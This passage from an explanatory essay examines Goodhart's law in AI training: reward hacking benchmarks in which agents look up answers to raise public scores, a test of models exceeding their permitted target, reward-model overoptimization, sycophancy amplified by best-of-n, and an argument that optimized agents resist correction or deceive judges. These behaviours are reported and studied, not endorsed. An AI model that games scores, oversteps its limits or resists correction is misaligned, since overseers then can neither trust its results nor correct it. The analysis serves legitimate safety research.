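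OpenAI published a related test in September 2026, though it measures whether a model respects limits more than whether it games a score. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

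### Is training like policy?

One can reasonably object to calling all this Goodhart's law. British banks already had a business to run before the Bank of England set any targets. When policy changed, they changed what they did, and a relationship economists had measured in past data broke down. A program that learns Go from scratch has no earlier business, and there may be no past relationship to break. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, an agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The old goal matters a great deal for a bank, but the Go program has none, so the reward was faulty from the beginning and training exposed the fault.

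The objection is weaker for finished models. The agents in BAITBENCH were not being retrained on the public score. They read the instructions, examined the data and chose a method, much as the people in the Kenya experiment changed how they used their phones once they could see the formula. METR's finding about visible scoring programs fits this comparison, although its two sets of tasks differed in other ways. Unlike the Kenyans, who kept the money they earned, the agents gained nothing obvious from a higher score.

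Their earlier training may take the place of a motive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. Specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. For DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model R1, the increase was 56%. *EvalSafetyGap* cites another benchmark on which V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a different reasoning model built from V3, hacked 13.9% of the time, about 23 times as often. Both comparisons show an increase, but its size in one would have been a very poor predictor of its size in the other.

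Goodhart's law would not have helped with that prediction, because it does not specify when or how a proxy will fail. In BAITBENCH, the agents were chasing a public score in all three tasks, yet the hacking rate was 82.5% in the task with the quirks, 72.5% in one with near-duplicate data, and 16.3% in one where the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn. Part of that last gap reflects the scoring, since agents often peeked at the answers but this counted as hacking only if the final solution depended on it. The rate also fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think this was because more data made honest methods work better. The exception was the task with the quirks, where looking up the answer remained the easiest way to get a high score.

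## When does pushing harder on a proxy harm the goal?

Whether more pressure does harm depends mainly on the proxy's error: how often it is huge, and whether it tends to be huge where the goal is low. The simple model behind the regressional variant shows why:

proxy = goal + error

Suppose a pupil's exam mark is the sum of knowledge (the goal) and luck (the error). The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1). As before, half of a high mark is luck on average, so a pupil with a mark of 3 has an expected knowledge of 1.5.

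Now suppose that luck is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Perhaps a few pupils have got hold of the answers. Someone with a good mark is still probably a good pupil, but the very highest marks mostly belong to the cheats, who know about as much as anyone else. The table compares the two cases. The heavy-tailed error is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance as the normal error.

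| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A goal of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, while a heavy-tailed error of 10 or more occurs about once in 5,000. So a proxy score of 10 is nearly always due to a huge error. The overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 in both columns, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

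### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look at the correlation between proxy and goal among only the options with the highest proxy scores. In their *weak* form of the law, this correlation falls to zero and further selection is useless. In the *strong* form it turns negative and further selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* form, in which the correlation fades but the goal keeps rising anyway. They also reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so the two papers give some of the same outcomes different names:

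| As selection gets stricter, the expected goal... | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising (normal goal and error) | very weak | benign |
| rises, then levels off | weak | weak |
| rises, then falls back to average | strong | weak |
| falls to its minimum | strong | strong |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be. If the correlation is 0.9, their rough rule is to pick no fewer than the top 49%. Safely picking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule comes from cases where the goal has a fixed maximum and the error is heavy-tailed. In a simulation where both the goal and the error were heavy-tailed, the rule would have set the limit at about the top 1 in 256, but the correlation didn't turn negative until about the top 1 in 4 million.

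Nearly all of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the outcome is always benign. The condition about variance matters. In their formula, the expected goal at a high proxy score is the score multiplied by

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

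where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be high where the goal is low. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so every extra point on the proxy lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. This could happen in an exam if luck mattered more than knowledge and the weakest pupils cheated the most. No heavy tail is needed.

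Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors come with low values of the goal. The goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. One would expect the opposite from the independent case, so the tail alone is not a reliable guide.

A developer can estimate the overall correlation by asking experts to judge a sample of outputs. The tail is much harder to estimate, because its outputs are so rare that an ordinary sample may contain none. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a tail test that developers could run before releasing a system, but the test needs an independent way to measure the goal.

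### Can two rewards never conflict?

In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks those two in the opposite order.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot can act at random, the proxy and the true reward can rank its options in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both, while always cleaning only the kitchen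 earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the system can use any policy, including those that act at random, two rewards will conflict for some policies unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. If the designer restricts the system to a finite list of policies, other safe proxies always exist.

The proof assumes a finite environment, but its main condition, that the system can act at random, is easy to check and true of most trained models. A developer should therefore expect any imperfect proxy to be hackable. Hackability is a poor measure of danger, though, because a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward disagree about which of just two policies is better, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition,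 in which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The heavy-tailed exam does not count as hacking under this definition, because the pupils it selects are never worse than average.

### Why reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction to move in.

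Imagine a walker in a fenced field who should get as far east as possible but has instructions to go north-east. At first, every step also takes her east. Then she reaches a fence that runs slightly west of north. She follows it because her instructions still count that as progress north-east overall, but each step now moves her west.

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. They generated the rewards at random, so we can't infer much from this figure about how often it would happen with carefully designed proxies.

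They also offer a rule for when to stop, which requires the designer to know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the walker knows that her instructions are off by at most 45 degrees, she should stop once each step gains her less than 0.71 of a step (the sine of 45 degrees) towards the north-east. That would stop her at the fence. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to be safe for any true reward within the angle.

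The main concern is the assumption about the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the designer learned the reward, or from expert judgments. If the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

Language models usually learn from a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on pushing too hard against one. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it choose between pairs of answers, then used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The small models were the proxies, and the gold model's score was the goal.

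They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to earn higher proxy scores. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is about log *n* − 1 when *n* is large. Writing *d* for its square root, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

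- Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later damage. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = 2, or the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

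Optimizing against larger reward models did less damage, and β shrank smoothly as the models grew. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the damage, though less smoothly, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimization, but overoptimized by about the same amount.

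The model with independent normal errors can't fully explain the fall, because in that model the goal never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after the extra length stops helping.

The experiment depends on the gold model being a good substitute for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out another source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. Developers could check part of this by paying people to judge answers produced under several levels of optimization pressure.

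### Have the curves held up?

Later work supports the general shape better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the goal. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, so the data were not enough to distinguish the two.

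The most thorough recent test is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the training data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to this quantity, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The fit was very close with clean labels and slightly looser when added noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

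Aouad and colleagues also derive the early part of Gao's curves, where the gold score grows in proportion to *d*, from a model in which gold scores follow a normal distribution. When they checked this assumption on four prompts, the scores were lopsided in all four. Their theory explains the gold score's rise and ceiling but not its fall, because in their proof the proxy is the best possible estimate of the goal given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never hurts on average. Their experiments used no human ratings, and they reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a language model.

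*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for language models and reward models of several sizes, but notes that its plots are not a fitted law. So nobody seems to have confirmed Gao's formulas for the fall in gold scores on current models, let alone with human judges.

One of Gao's predictions has some later support. The reinforcement learning formula implies that retraining the reward model *k* times along the way gives a gain proportional to log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less each time.

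The fall can also be avoided in principle. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a version of best-of-*n* whose performance does not decline as *n* grows. This version still has a setting to tune, and otherwise performs about as well as the ordinary one.

### Does it help to stay close to the starting model?

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from its initial version, hoping to keep the model where the proxy is reliable. In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that it can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

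Suppose one of a model's answers in a million gets 1,000 points by mistake, while the other scores follow a standard normal distribution. If the model changes to give the wrongly scored answer 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10. The other 99% of its answers are the same as before, so progress toward the goal hardly changes, and the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08. If the scores followed a normal distribution with the same variance, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 25. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy enough tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence.

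The proof shows only that such a model exists. Training might never produce it, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty can raise the goal's value without limit.

Developers can look at the tail of the proxy's scores for clues about the tail of its errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores of both looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and newer reward models could behave differently.

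Gao's gold scores could have fallen even if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the goal, because whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make the answer worse. Flattery is a plausible example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-*n* increases any bad behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, and finds evidence of this problem for a nontrivial share of prompts in standard tests. This dependence is easier to check than the shape of a tail because raters can look for a particular fault in high-scoring answers, but they have to know which fault to look for.

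### Should there be a limit on optimization?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from these results that there should be a "principled limit" on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Training never achieves its objective perfectly, and no formal objective captures everything the developers want, so there is always a gap between proxy and goal. Nobody can know how heavy the gap's tail is, because the goal can't be written down as a formula. Maier and colleagues expect it to be heavier than the goal's, because the gap can grow in every direction that the proxy ignores. They conclude that the strong form is a "plausible default".

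They add that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to harm the goal, and that highly optimized agents will tend to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any objective. Optimizing past that point could therefore mean losing control permanently. To prevent this, they suggest stopping training early or limiting the model's capacity.

The gap is hard to dispute, but the step from it to the strong form is weak. Not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions. They also say that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. That condition is too strict, because if the goal and the error have identical normal distributions, neither tail is thinner, yet the goal keeps rising as the proxy is pushed harder.

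Even if they are right about the tail, an error that is independent of the goal usually brings the goal back to average, which would make the optimized system useless but no worse than an unoptimized one. For the goal to fall further, the errors have to be largest where the goal is low. Gao's falling scores and the example of flattery suggest this does happen, so it would have been better to base the argument on dependence between the error and the goal than on heavy tails.

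Developers also have less need to know the breaking point in advance if they can notice when they have passed it. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, and a developer who keeps collecting independent human judgments can watch for a similar fall. This would fail if the system deceived its judges or if the damage were irreversible. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may stop holding once models can manipulate the proxy. So the case for a limit fixed in advance rests mostly on the prediction that advanced systems will resist correction, which the theorems about proxies do not address.

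Choosing where to put the limit is also a problem. If the breaking point is unknowable, nobody can tell whether a given limit falls before it. Karwowski's rule gives a definite stopping point, but only if the designer already knows how wrong the proxy could be.
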